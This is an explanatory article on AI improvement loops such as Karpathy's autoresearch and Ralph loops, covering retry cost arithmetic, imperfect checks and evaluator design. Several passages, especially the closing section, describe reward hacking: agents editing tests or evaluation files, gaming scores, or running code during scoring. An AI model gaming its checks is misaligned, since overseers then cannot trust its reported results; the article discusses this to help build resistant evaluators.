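# Iterative improvement loops for AI agents: proposing, testing and keeping changes

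## How an improvement loop works

An improvement loop is a procedure that repeatedly proposes a change to something, evaluates the changed version, and keeps or discards it. The loop can change a computer program, a prompt, a recipe for training a neural network, or the software of the agent that proposes the changes. Engineers ran such loops long before language models existed, using random numbers or statistical formulas to generate the changes. Since about 2023, large language models have increasingly generated them instead, often as AI agents, which can read and edit files, run programs and act on the output for hours without a person approving each step.

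A proposer makes the changes. Each changed version is called a candidate until it is accepted or rejected. The incumbent is the currently accepted version, which a candidate has to beat. An evaluator (a test suite, a benchmark script, sometimes another language model acting as judge) scores the candidate, and the acceptance rule determines from the scores whether it replaces the incumbent. Most loops also keep a memory of past attempts, including failures, so that the proposer does not retry ideas that have already failed.

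```
incumbent = starting_version
best = evaluate(incumbent)
memory = [(incumbent, best)]
while budget_remains():
    candidate = propose(incumbent, memory)
    score = evaluate(candidate)
    if accept(score, best): incumbent, best = candidate, score
    memory.append((candidate, score))
```

Loops differ almost entirely in how they implement `propose`, `evaluate` and `accept`. The proposer can make random changes or use the strongest model available, and the other lines stay the same. This version is a hill climb because it always builds on the incumbent, replaces it only when a candidate looks better, and never returns to an earlier version. Other loops keep an archive of past versions from which new candidates can branch, so later candidates can still build on a version that lost early on.

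### Autoresearch as a working example

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released an improvement loop whose code is short enough to read in an evening. An agent runs overnight and tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). The code is a cut-down version of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small models cheaply.

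In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), only three files matter. `prepare.py` fixes the constants, fetches the text and contains the evaluation, and nobody edits it during a run. `train.py` holds the model, the training loop and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights). It is the only file the agent edits, and the agent can change anything in it. `program.md` holds instructions in plain English, which the human edits.

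Every experiment trains a model from scratch for exactly five minutes of wall-clock time, not counting start-up, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. Because every experiment gets the same training time, results are comparable whatever the agent has changed, including the model's size. The drawback, Karpathy notes, is that results from different machines are not comparable, because a faster GPU does more training in five minutes.

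The score is validation bits per byte, or `val_bpb`, and lower is better. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, in units called nats. The evaluation adds up these losses over a body of text kept apart from the training data and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

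bits per byte = (total loss in nats) ÷ (ln 2 × total bytes)

The ln 2 only converts nats to bits. Suppose a token is four bytes long and the model gave it a probability of 1/16. The loss is then 4 bits over 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. Loss per token would be a poor measure here, because a model with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. The number of bytes is the same whatever the vocabulary. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a tutorial on the code, each evaluation covers 40 × 524,288 tokens, or about 21 million.

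In each turn of the loop, the agent looks at the current code, picks an idea, edits `train.py` and commits the edit to git, which records each version of the project. It runs the script, sends the output to a log file to keep the text from filling its context, and reads the score. If the score has improved, the commit stays and becomes the incumbent. If not, the agent resets the code to its previous state. Either way, it adds a line to a results table with the commit, the score, the memory used, a status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description of what it tried. Git does not track this table, so resetting the code does not erase the record of a failed attempt.

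The instructions also cover cases where the agent might not know what to do. In a fork of the repository for Apple computers, also called *autoresearch*, the agent kills any run that passes ten minutes and counts it as a failure. It may fix a crash caused by a typo, but should give up on an idea that is fundamentally flawed. A gain of 0.001 is probably not worth adding twenty lines of ugly code, but is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. The agent must never stop to ask whether it should continue, because the human "might be asleep".

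The fork also shows how easily one part of the loop can be replaced without changing the rest. Its owner kept the evaluator and rewrote the acceptance rule. The new rule can accept a candidate whose score is worse by less than 0.003 if it processes text more than 25% faster, and can reject one with a slightly better score if speed drops by more than 15%. Two people with the same agent and evaluator but different acceptance rules could therefore end up with different incumbents.

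The loop is an English instruction in `program.md`, not a `while` statement in code, so it runs only as long as the agent follows that instruction. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (March 2026), a newsletter digest of that week's posts, relays one user's report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would not keep to the instruction to loop forever, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments. The ban on editing the evaluation file also depends on the agent's obedience, because Karpathy tells users to start the agent with all permission checks disabled. An agent that ignored the ban could engage in reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

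### What the runs found

In an early run, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments, according to a chart that Karpathy published with the release and Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. The first change it kept halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights, which allowed more updates in five minutes. It then kept a longer cool-down of the learning rate, a slightly deeper network, shorter attention windows (how far back in the text some layers can look) and several changes to learning rates. A larger run on eight GPUs had kept 29 of 276 experiments. Most ideas failed in both runs, but the loop could tolerate this because each failure took only a few minutes and needed no one's attention.

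The best-known figures come from an overnight run on 8 March. VentureBeat reports that over 126 experiments the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a drop of 0.0282, or 2.8%. Its source is a session report that the agent posted, on Karpathy's behalf, to the repository's discussion board. The drop means that the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) the model gives to each byte of unseen text rose from about 50.1% to 51.1%. These gains took more than 126 experiments to find, because the agent began by applying improvements from an earlier session, including the halved batch and the deeper network. It then spent most of the night trying new changes, of which the most successful were to weight decay and the initial values of the weights.

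The measured gain may overstate the real one. The validation text here is the selection set, the data whose scores decide which changes the loop keeps. An agent that tries a hundred changes against the same text will keep some that happen to suit that text or that got lucky with a random seed. Measuring the real gain requires a held-out set, which is data that plays no part in choosing changes. The overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set. Autoresearch as released has no held-out set, and within days a user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would "spoil" the validation data. Another user doubted that the drop mattered, and Karpathy replied, as quoted by VentureBeat, that "these are real and substantial gains".

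A second, longer run gave better evidence. Karpathy let a private version of autoresearch work for two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. According to Latent Space's summary of Karpathy's post, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 whose gains were additive. Karpathy then applied those changes to a 24-layer model, which the loop had never trained.

The result appears in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the project's own log of records. It tracks the shortest time taken, on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, an average over 22 tests. The record fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a cut of 11%. The launch command differed from the previous record's only in the amount of training text per model parameter, which fell from 9.5 tokens to 8.7, so the improved recipe beat GPT-2 with less data.

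This result is stronger evidence than the overnight score because it came from a model of a different size and was measured on CORE, a set of tests, rather than on the bits per byte that the loop had been lowering. CORE scores vary between runs of the same recipe: when Karpathy ran the previous record's command seven times, they ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and some missed the threshold of 0.2565. Five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690, well above the threshold.

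In the same log, the previous record cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, more than three times the saving from the agent's 700 attempts. That drop came mainly from a different training dataset, which Karpathy tried on a user's tip after several others had made results worse. A loop can only find improvements in what its designer lets it change. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent could not have found the better dataset because the data pipeline is in the file it may not edit.

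METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classes the nanochat speed-ups as anecdotes about autonomous contributions. It is more interested in publicly tracked records that allow agents' contributions to be compared with human progress over time. That seems a fair description of the evidence in the spring. A second round of autoresearch then broke the nanochat record, bringing the time down to 1.65 hours. In June, CLS (2026), in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, announced the best results yet on nanochat and two other kinds of benchmark, all from one system that was not adapted to the separate tasks.

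### Changing a product and changing the producer

The pseudocode does not specify what the incumbent is. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) quotes Karpathy's claim that a swarm of agents can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Others took up the idea at once. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of the loop on Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template engine, with the test suite and a speed benchmark as the evaluator. Willison (2026) reports that after around 120 experiments Liquid parsed and rendered templates 53% faster, with 61% fewer memory allocations. An advertising executive proposed using the loop to improve sales emails, with the rate of positive replies as the score.

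In all these cases the loop changes a product. It can also change whatever makes the product, and it helps to distinguish five kinds of target.

| What the loop changes | What one candidate is | What happens to the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | A new version of a program, design or text | Nothing, except that its memory grows |
| A prompt | Reworded instructions for a model | Nothing, unless the prompt is its own |
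| A harness | Different tools, memory or control code around a model | Nothing, unless the harness is its own |
| The agent's own code | An edited copy of the program that makes the proposals | The edited copy makes the next proposal |
| Model weights | A further-trained version of a model | Nothing, unless the agent runs on those weights |

A harness is everything around a language model that makes it an agent: the prompts, tools, memory and control code. A loop is self-modifying when the agent that proposes the changes is also the one being changed. As the table suggests, this doesn't depend on the type of file being edited. Rewriting a customer-service bot's prompt is product work, but an agent that rewrites its own prompt is modifying itself, even if the edit looks exactly the same.

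When an agent makes Liquid faster, it gets no better at finding speed-ups, and the easy ones run out. When an agent improves itself, later proposals come from a changed agent, which may be better at making them. This is why people hope (and fear) that each gain will make further gains easier. That can happen only if the evaluator scores the same skill that proposing improvements requires. An agent that gets better at answering customers' emails will not get better at rewriting agents as a result. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that edits its own code, is scored on programming tasks.

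Evaluation also becomes harder. A template engine passes or fails its tests in seconds, but an agent has to be run on enough tasks to average out luck, and then its work has to be scored. Each candidate therefore takes many times more work to evaluate, and the score is less certain. Mistakes can also be harder to fix. A later candidate can repair a bad change to a product, but a bad change to the producer, once accepted, affects every later proposal, including attempts to repair it.

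By this standard autoresearch is product work, because the code the agent works on belongs to another, much smaller model. VentureBeat blurred this by writing that the agent "reads its own source code", which would make it self-modification. Kahn describes it correctly, and notes that the experiment was not quite the recursive self-improvement that safety researchers worry about. The producer does change in autoresearch, but a person changes it by rewriting `program.md` between runs. Karpathy treats this as the real object of study and wants to find the instructions that give the fastest research progress. People write little of even that file, which Karpathy has said is "90% AI written".

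The model being improved can also become the one that proposes changes, but more slowly. Karpathy expects every leading AI laboratory to let swarms of agents tune small models and then apply the best ideas to larger ones. If the larger model later takes over as the proposer, each turn of the loop takes as long as training and releasing a model.

### Ancestry, and the quarrel over automated machine learning

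The basic procedure dates from the 1960s, when Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in Berlin, at first to find better shapes for objects in a stream of air or water. In the simplest version, one parent is randomly altered to produce one offspring, and the better of the two becomes the next parent. Autoresearch is almost the same, except that an agent chooses the changes instead of making them at random.

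Automated machine learning, or AutoML, applied the idea to neural networks. It includes automatically choosing hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and neural architecture search, which looks for a better network layout. Li and Talwalkar's *What is neural architecture search?* (2018) describes the appeal of replacing experts' slow, ad hoc work with automatic discovery. It also raises the doubts of the time about whether the specialised methods worked and whether they cost too much. A third line of work uses language models to write the candidates as programs, as in Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). By mid-2025, programmers were also running a cruder loop, the "Ralph Wiggum" technique of the Australian developer Geoffrey Huntley. Tan describes it as one line of shell script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt to a coding agent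 until the job is done.

Kahn reports that critics told Karpathy autoresearch had rediscovered part of AutoML, which Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. AutoML also runs a series of experiments in an optimisation loop to choose data, architecture and settings. Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". Autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and can use the internet.

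The critics are right that the loop is the same as a classical tuner's, but Karpathy is right that the `propose` step is different. A classical tuner searches parameters and ranges that a person has set beforehand, and it cannot add a parameter. An agent with a text editor can change anything the file can express, and it can read a paper first.

The agent made little use of that freedom in March. Nearly every labelled win on the chart of 83 experiments changed a number or a pattern, such as batch size, depth, window length or learning rate, that a classical tuner could have searched once someone had exposed it as a setting. Karpathy conceded in an online exchange that without more specific instructions the agent falls back on something like hyperparameter tuning, and that "autotune" had been a candidate for the project's name. According to Backlist's one-line entry on *NanoGPT-Bench*, a months-long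 research task, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, along with autoresearch, also mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made.

The second round, which reached 1.65 hours, is the best evidence against the critics. Karpathy had changed the instructions and told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. The agent did more tuning, but it also wrote code for new network components, some of which helped. A tuner limited to fixed settings could not have done that. However, the ideas came from other people, and a human had to tell the agent to look for them. For the plain tuning that made up most of the first runs, it is still unclear whether an agent finds good settings any faster than a classical optimiser with the same budget of tokens, money or computing time.

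## When repeated cheap attempts beat one careful attempt

Autoresearch can discard most of its experiments because each one costs little. On another task, the same approach could waste money or fill a codebase with mistakes. Whether many cheap attempts beat one careful attempt depends on how often each kind succeeds, how much attempts and checks cost, and how often a check passes a bad candidate. Here, an attempt produces one candidate, and a check is one run of the evaluator on that candidate.

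The arithmetic is easiest for a task that is either done or not done, such as fixing a bug, where the loop stops at the first candidate that passes. It also applies to a loop that tries to raise a score, if "success" means scoring higher than the current best version.

### Costs when the check is never wrong

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

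chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a cheap attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 15% of the time, while a careful attempt, by a stronger model that works for longer, costs $2 and succeeds 60% of the time. The chance that at least one cheap attempt succeeds is 56% with five attempts, 62% with six and 96% with twenty. Six cheap attempts are therefore slightly more likely to produce a success than one careful attempt, and they cost $0.60 instead of $2.

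The loop also has to recognise the success. Suppose each check costs $0.02 and is never wrong. The loop always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − *p*, a third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. These add up to 1/*p* attempts on average, each with its own check:

expected cost per success = (attempt cost + check cost) ÷ *p*

That is $0.12 ÷ 0.15 = $0.80 for cheap attempts and $2.02 ÷ 0.60 = $3.37 for careful ones.

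Checking adds more to the cost of the cheap option, which needs 6.7 checks per success, compared with 1.7 for the careful one. The two options cost the same at about $0.53 a check, and above that the careful attempt is cheaper, even when the check is perfect. Running a test suite usually costs less than that, but having an engineer read each patch costs far more, so repeated cheap attempts mainly suit work that a machine can check.

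### Attempts that fail on the same tasks

Both formulas assume that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. But attempts often use the same model and prompt and repeat the same misunderstanding, and an average success rate hides this. Suppose the 15% is an average across tasks, where the cheap model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at half the tasks and never solves the other half. Ten attempts then find a success on 49% of tasks instead of 80%, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. If the loop stops after ten failed attempts, each success costs $1.63 instead of $0.80, because the loop spends $1.20 on every task the model can't solve. If the loop continues until it succeeds, there is no limit to the cost.

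Real tasks tend to vary in difficulty, so repeated attempts help less than the simple formula predicts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves each of 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

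Adding a second model helps only a little, because different models often fail on the same problems. Adding Google's Gemma-7B to the Llama model raised the success rate by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. All 175 coding agents in Iyengar's data also failed on the same 26 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects.

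### When the check passes wrong candidates

Let *f* be the share of wrong candidates that the check passes. On each attempt the loop accepts a correct candidate with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, so

share of accepted results that are correct = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it likelier that the loop accepts something, but they do nothing to make the accepted candidate correct. If the check passes 5% of wrong candidates, 78% of accepted cheap results are correct, against 97% of accepted careful ones. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending with a correct result is this share multiplied by the chance that anything passes at all. For the cheap attempts, that gives:

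| Cheap attempts allowed | Correct result, perfect check | Correct result, check passes 5% of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 51% |
| 10 | 80% | 69% |
| 20 | 96% | 77% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 78% |

With few attempts the imperfect check hardly matters. With many, it sets the ceiling.

Whether the ceiling matters depends on the cost of a wrong acceptance. An accepted result costs $0.62 on average with cheap attempts ($0.12 divided by the 19.25% chance that an attempt passes) and $3.26 with careful ones. The careful option costs $2.63 more per accepted result and avoids about 0.19 wrong acceptances, so it is the better choice once a wrong acceptance costs more than about $14. If every wrong result must also be replaced by a correct one, the threshold drops to about $10, because the cheap option produces more wrong results. A subtle bug in software that people use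 can easily cost more than that, while a bad draft that a later stage catches automatically may cost almost nothing.

On a mixture of easy and hopeless tasks, extra attempts lower the share of accepted results that are correct. In the example with two kinds of task, 78% of the results accepted on the first attempt are correct. The share falls to 64% by the tenth attempt, and to 45% if the loop continues until every task has an accepted result. This happens because the loop finishes the solvable tasks early and keeps retrying the hopeless ones until it accepts a wrong result.

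Checks also reject correct candidates. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a rule-based checker that passed no wrong mathematics answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In the worked example, this would raise the cost per success of the cheap attempts from $0.80 to $0.89. Retrying solves the problem only if the rejections are random, and many come from formatting or notation that the same model is likely to repeat. Wrong rejections do more harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar found that filtering a coding agent's only attempt through a language-model judge lowered its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 32.5% to 25.1%.

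### What repeated sampling achieved

The best-known case for repetition comes from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an inexpensive open model, up to 250 independent attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one. Repetition was also good value:

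| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

The same figures show that attempts are far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of solving every issue, five attempts would have solved 58% of the issues. Five attempts actually solved about 30%, and 250 solved just under 58%.

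Given the same amount of computing, the smaller of two Llama-3 models beat the larger on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger almost always did better on competitive programming. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of those programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests, which treats the tests as a perfect check. Without such a check, most of the gain from extra attempts disappeared. On competition mathematics, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

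In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry small programming problems until a solution passed the ordinary tests, then graded that solution on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the hidden tests more often. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many times they retried, because GPT-4o's unfiltered answers were right more often than their accepted ones.

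They then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong acceptance a penalty. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computing. At high enough penalties, it was zero. In the worked example, about 3.5 accepted cheap results are right for every one that is wrong, so a penalty of 4 makes the cheap attempts a net loss even if they are free. The best number varied a good deal between models, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and at low penalties some models gained from many more attempts.

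Iyengar's 2026 reanalysis found that, on the same kind of programming problems, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to pass. Stroebl and colleagues had instead measured how many accepted answers were wrong. The worked example gives both kinds of attempt the same *f*, which overstates the careful one's advantage. But because the careful attempt is more often right, its accepted results would remain more reliable until its *f* reached 42.5%, with the cheap attempt's *f* still at 5%.

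Measured rates at which checks pass incorrect candidates fall on both sides of 5%. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that the original tests for a set of programming problems passed 8.27% of incorrect solutions on average, and 2.11% after the researchers added generated tests. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a model trained to write tests for proposed repairs passed 27.0% of incorrect ones, and further training by trial and error lowered this to 12.6%. A language-model judge picked at random from the eight in Iyengar's data passed 51% of wrong mathematics answers. The table puts these rates into the formula, assuming that no check rejects a correct candidate.

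| Check | Wrong candidates passed | Correct among accepted, 15% attempts | Correct among accepted, 60% attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tests plus generated tests | 2% | 89% | 99% |
| Original code tests | 8% | 68% | 95% |
| Test writer after further training | 13% | 58% | 92% |
| Test writer before it | 27% | 40% | 85% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 51% | 26% | 75% |

A few checks can be much weaker than the average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks in two sets of coding problems accepted a wrong patch. These figures are shares of tasks, so they don't give *f*, but a loop that retries hundreds of times has many chances to find such a flaw in the tests.

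Adding more judges does not reliably fix a lenient check. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority verdict of nine. On graduate-level science questions, using the majority raised the success rate by 4.8 points when the model made 64 attempts. On mathematics it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Repeated attempts also helped newer models more when tests, rather than the model, were used to choose the result. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that five parallel attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, raised average scores from 67.6 to 82.0 with tests used to choose the result, but only from 68.2 to 72.3 when the model chose.

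### One long run or many short ones

The figures so far mostly concern problems that a model can solve in minutes. Research engineering, such as reproducing a paper's experiments, takes hours, and good comparisons between one long run and many short runs with the same total time are scarce. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model spent 36 hours trying to replicate machine-learning papers. It was ahead of human researchers in the early hours, but they overtook it after 24 hours. Restarting an agent that has stopped making progress might help, but the experiment did not test splitting the same hours into shorter runs.

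*RHO* (2026) describes coding agents that write control programs for seven simulated robot manipulation tasks. A single agent run with unlimited turns scored between 13% and 30%, depending on the model, because the agents submitted their work too soon. A loop that started such runs repeatedly and built on the best program reached 70%. The loop also had a larger budget, which may explain some of the gain. The experiment does show that an agent may stop too soon even when it is allowed to continue.

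New attempts can start afresh or build on earlier ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that building on earlier programs beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, by Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), editing the best program so far beat repeated fresh edits of the original on two of three mathematics problems.

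*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that engineers run a coding agent once and need it to work, because each run is too slow and expensive to repeat fifty times and pick the best output. An attempt can cost far more than the ten cents in the worked example. Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, had Claude Code improve a file-compression program over ten iterations, clearing its context before each one, and paid about $4 an iteration. At that price, attempts that succeed 15% of the time cost about $27 per success. Autoresearch avoids much of this expense by running its short experiments inside one long agent session, rather than paying for a new agent to read the project every five minutes.

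### Rerunning a coding agent until its tests pass

The simplest way to repeat attempts is Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" technique, now usually called a Ralph loop, in which a shell script gives an agent the same prompt again and again. Each run starts a new copy of the agent with an empty context but access to the files from earlier runs. By May 2026 several coding tools had built-in commands for repeating a task or pursuing a goal, according to *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026).

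The version that stops when the tests pass follows the formula above and has the same weakness. If the agent cannot do the task and has unlimited attempts, the loop can end only when a wrong candidate passes. If the tests let through 5% of wrong candidates, this takes 20 attempts on average. The programmer then sees passing tests, just as they would after a success. An agent that can edit the tests may get a wrong candidate to pass much sooner by reward hacking.

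The loop also depends on correct instructions, because nobody corrects them between attempts. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) describes one loop that wrote specifications for a productivity app and another that built the app from them. The specifications were "way off base" and the result was poor. Dex concluded that someone still exploring what they want probably should not use the technique. Loops left running too long also add things nobody asked for, in one case support for post-quantum cryptography. Dex says the point of the technique is to "carve off small bits of work into independent context windows", not to run forever.

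Some evidence suggests that an empty context helps. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that models get worse at fixing their own code as a debugging session goes on. Fresh starts at calculated moments improved all six models tested, one of them from 72.6% to 82.8%. But a fresh copy may repeat the old mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studied small models, 67% of runs with clean restarts got stuck repeating a failed action, compared with 29% with an ordinary harness. Even when the model couldn't see the failed action, it could arrive at it again because it had the same goal and tools. A harness that kept only an abstract record of the failure and blocked exact repeats reduced the figure to 4%.

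Telling the agent what went wrong can make a retry better than an independent attempt. *CIPHER* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that sends failed code to an editor for repair. On one benchmark, 59.7% of steps ran on the first attempt. Three independent attempts would have raised this to about 93%, but with repair it reached at least 99%. This benchmark figure shows only that the code ran, not that the analysis was right. On Terminal-Bench, where the tests check the actual task, Wang and colleagues found that agents shown the previous result before each retry solved 87.1% of tasks within five attempts, compared with 82.0% for five parallel attempts.

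The plain Ralph loop has a weaker record. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three other loops on long software projects made of many dependent pieces. The Ralph loop completed 7.84% of the projects, while the others completed between 17.65% and 24.11%. The budgets were not matched, since the Ralph runs used about 13 rounds of context on average and the others used 33 to 98. The benchmark also gave agents no running report of which pieces had passed, which made it harder than the usual setting, where a failed test prompts the next attempt.

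In the same study, restarting agents on unfinished work raised the share of projects that Claude Opus 4.7 completed from 16.96% to 25.00%, and improved results for nearly every other combination of model and harness. Restarts give an agent more compute as well as another chance, so this is evidence that continuing is useful, but weaker evidence that it is the best use of the money.

Elsewhere the measured gains are small or hard to isolate. In *AgentBrew* (2026), adding a Ralph loop to a system that learns from failed mathematics problems raised its training success rate from 89.6% to 92.2% on one set and from 87.6% to 91.3% on another. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) uses the loop to turn software projects into test programs for simulated processors. The task suits the loop well because the specification is fixed and each candidate must build as a self-contained program, run without crashing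 and complete the part of the code under study. The loop sets aside projects that cannot meet these conditions. But its repairs include replacing optional features with stubs, so a pass does not mean that the whole original program works.

Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence of the claimed benefits in the practitioner writing they reviewed. They found signs of autonomous agent loops in 217 of 36,710 software repositories. Taken together, the evidence suggests that retries work when the tests are good and each attempt uses information about earlier failures, but the shell script itself has not been shown to add anything.

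### What to check before starting

A small trial can supply most of the numbers. It needs tasks like the real ones and a trustworthy way to label the results, such as a person or a much larger test suite. Iyengar's method uses such a trial, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task, to choose the number of attempts, the models and the amount of checking. Across the settings tested, the best version came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

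Repeated attempts help only on tasks where the chance of success is above zero, and you can't tell which tasks those are from an average success rate across tasks. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, twenty failures in a row happen only about 4% of the time, so a run of twenty failures is a good reason to stop and change the model, the instructions or the task.

Running the check on candidates known to be wrong gives an estimate of its false-acceptance rate. If it rejects 60 out of 60, the rate is probably below 5%. The wrong candidates should come from the model that will run in the loop, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. The test needs repeating when the model changes. The effort of checking should include any human review, which alone can change whether repeated attempts beat one careful attempt.

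Errors also need to be reversible. Autoresearch can discard a bad edit with one git command, but an agent can't unsend an email or restore a customer's deleted data that has no backup. The $0.80 figure doesn't include any damage from failed attempts, and the cheap option fails 5.7 times for every success, compared with 0.7 times for the careful one. If each failure does more than about 51 cents' worth of damage, the careful attempt is cheaper even if the check is perfect. Running attempts in an isolated copy of the project keeps that damage close to zero.

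Finally, the trial can show whether the attempts vary enough. If single attempts succeed 15% of the time, ten independent attempts should solve about 80% of tasks. If they solve only half, the attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, and ten more will add little. It then makes sense to keep the cheap attempts for the tasks they can solve and spend the $2 on the rest.

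## Building the evaluator and guarding it against gaming

An improvement loop's evaluator must catch honest mistakes, which is the main job of tests written for human programmers, and also withstand reward hacking by hundreds of candidates. Most of the work of protecting it has to happen before the first run.

### The steps in order

The first step is to choose a measurable goal. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for the commercial version of Google DeepMind's program-writing loop, recommends scores that vary continuously, because a pass or fail gives the search too little guidance. It also recommends using only three to five metrics.

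The evaluator next needs pass-or-fail constraints for requirements that no gain in score can make up for. A faster program that gives wrong answers should get no score at all. One loop, covered later with search methods, picked a scheduling program that got the top score by placing only 3 of 300 transactions. A check that every transaction had been placed would have ruled it out.

Some constraints take judgement to check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Meta in which an agent writes benchmarks for other agents. A benchmark scores well if the other agents do badly on it, so the agent could score well by setting impossible tasks. To prevent this, a language-model judge checks each version on five criteria, including feasibility, and a version that fails any of them cannot become the incumbent. In one run, the fifth version was the hardest yet but failed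 on feasibility. The loop went back to the third version, and the eighth version was harder than the fifth and passed every check.

Every trial then needs the same budget, as in autoresearch, so that a candidate can't score higher just by using more compute. The limit also affects what the loop finds. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), an autoresearch-style loop first enlarged its network in the ordinary way. When that stopped improving results within the five-minute training limit, the loop invented a way to add capacity with less compute.

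The fourth step is to prevent the agent from changing the evaluator. In autoresearch, only an instruction protects the evaluation file, and *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that written instructions do not bind an agent the way executable code does. *AQuA* (2026), a trading-research loop, enforces the restriction in code. Its model chooses and configures components from a fixed list and cannot write to the data loader, the data split or the evaluator.

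File permissions alone may not be enough, because an evaluator usually has to run the candidate's code, which may interfere with the scoring. *BenchShield* (2026) found a recurring weakness in which opening the agent's submitted file let the agent's code run during evaluation. It is safer to run the candidate in a separate process that returns only its output, and to score that output outside that process.

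Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used an isolated evaluator of this kind to audit an ordinary one. They treated a submission as suspect if it passed the ordinary evaluator but failed the isolated one. They counted it as a hack only if its code also contained a known exploit, because a strict evaluator can fail legitimate submissions.

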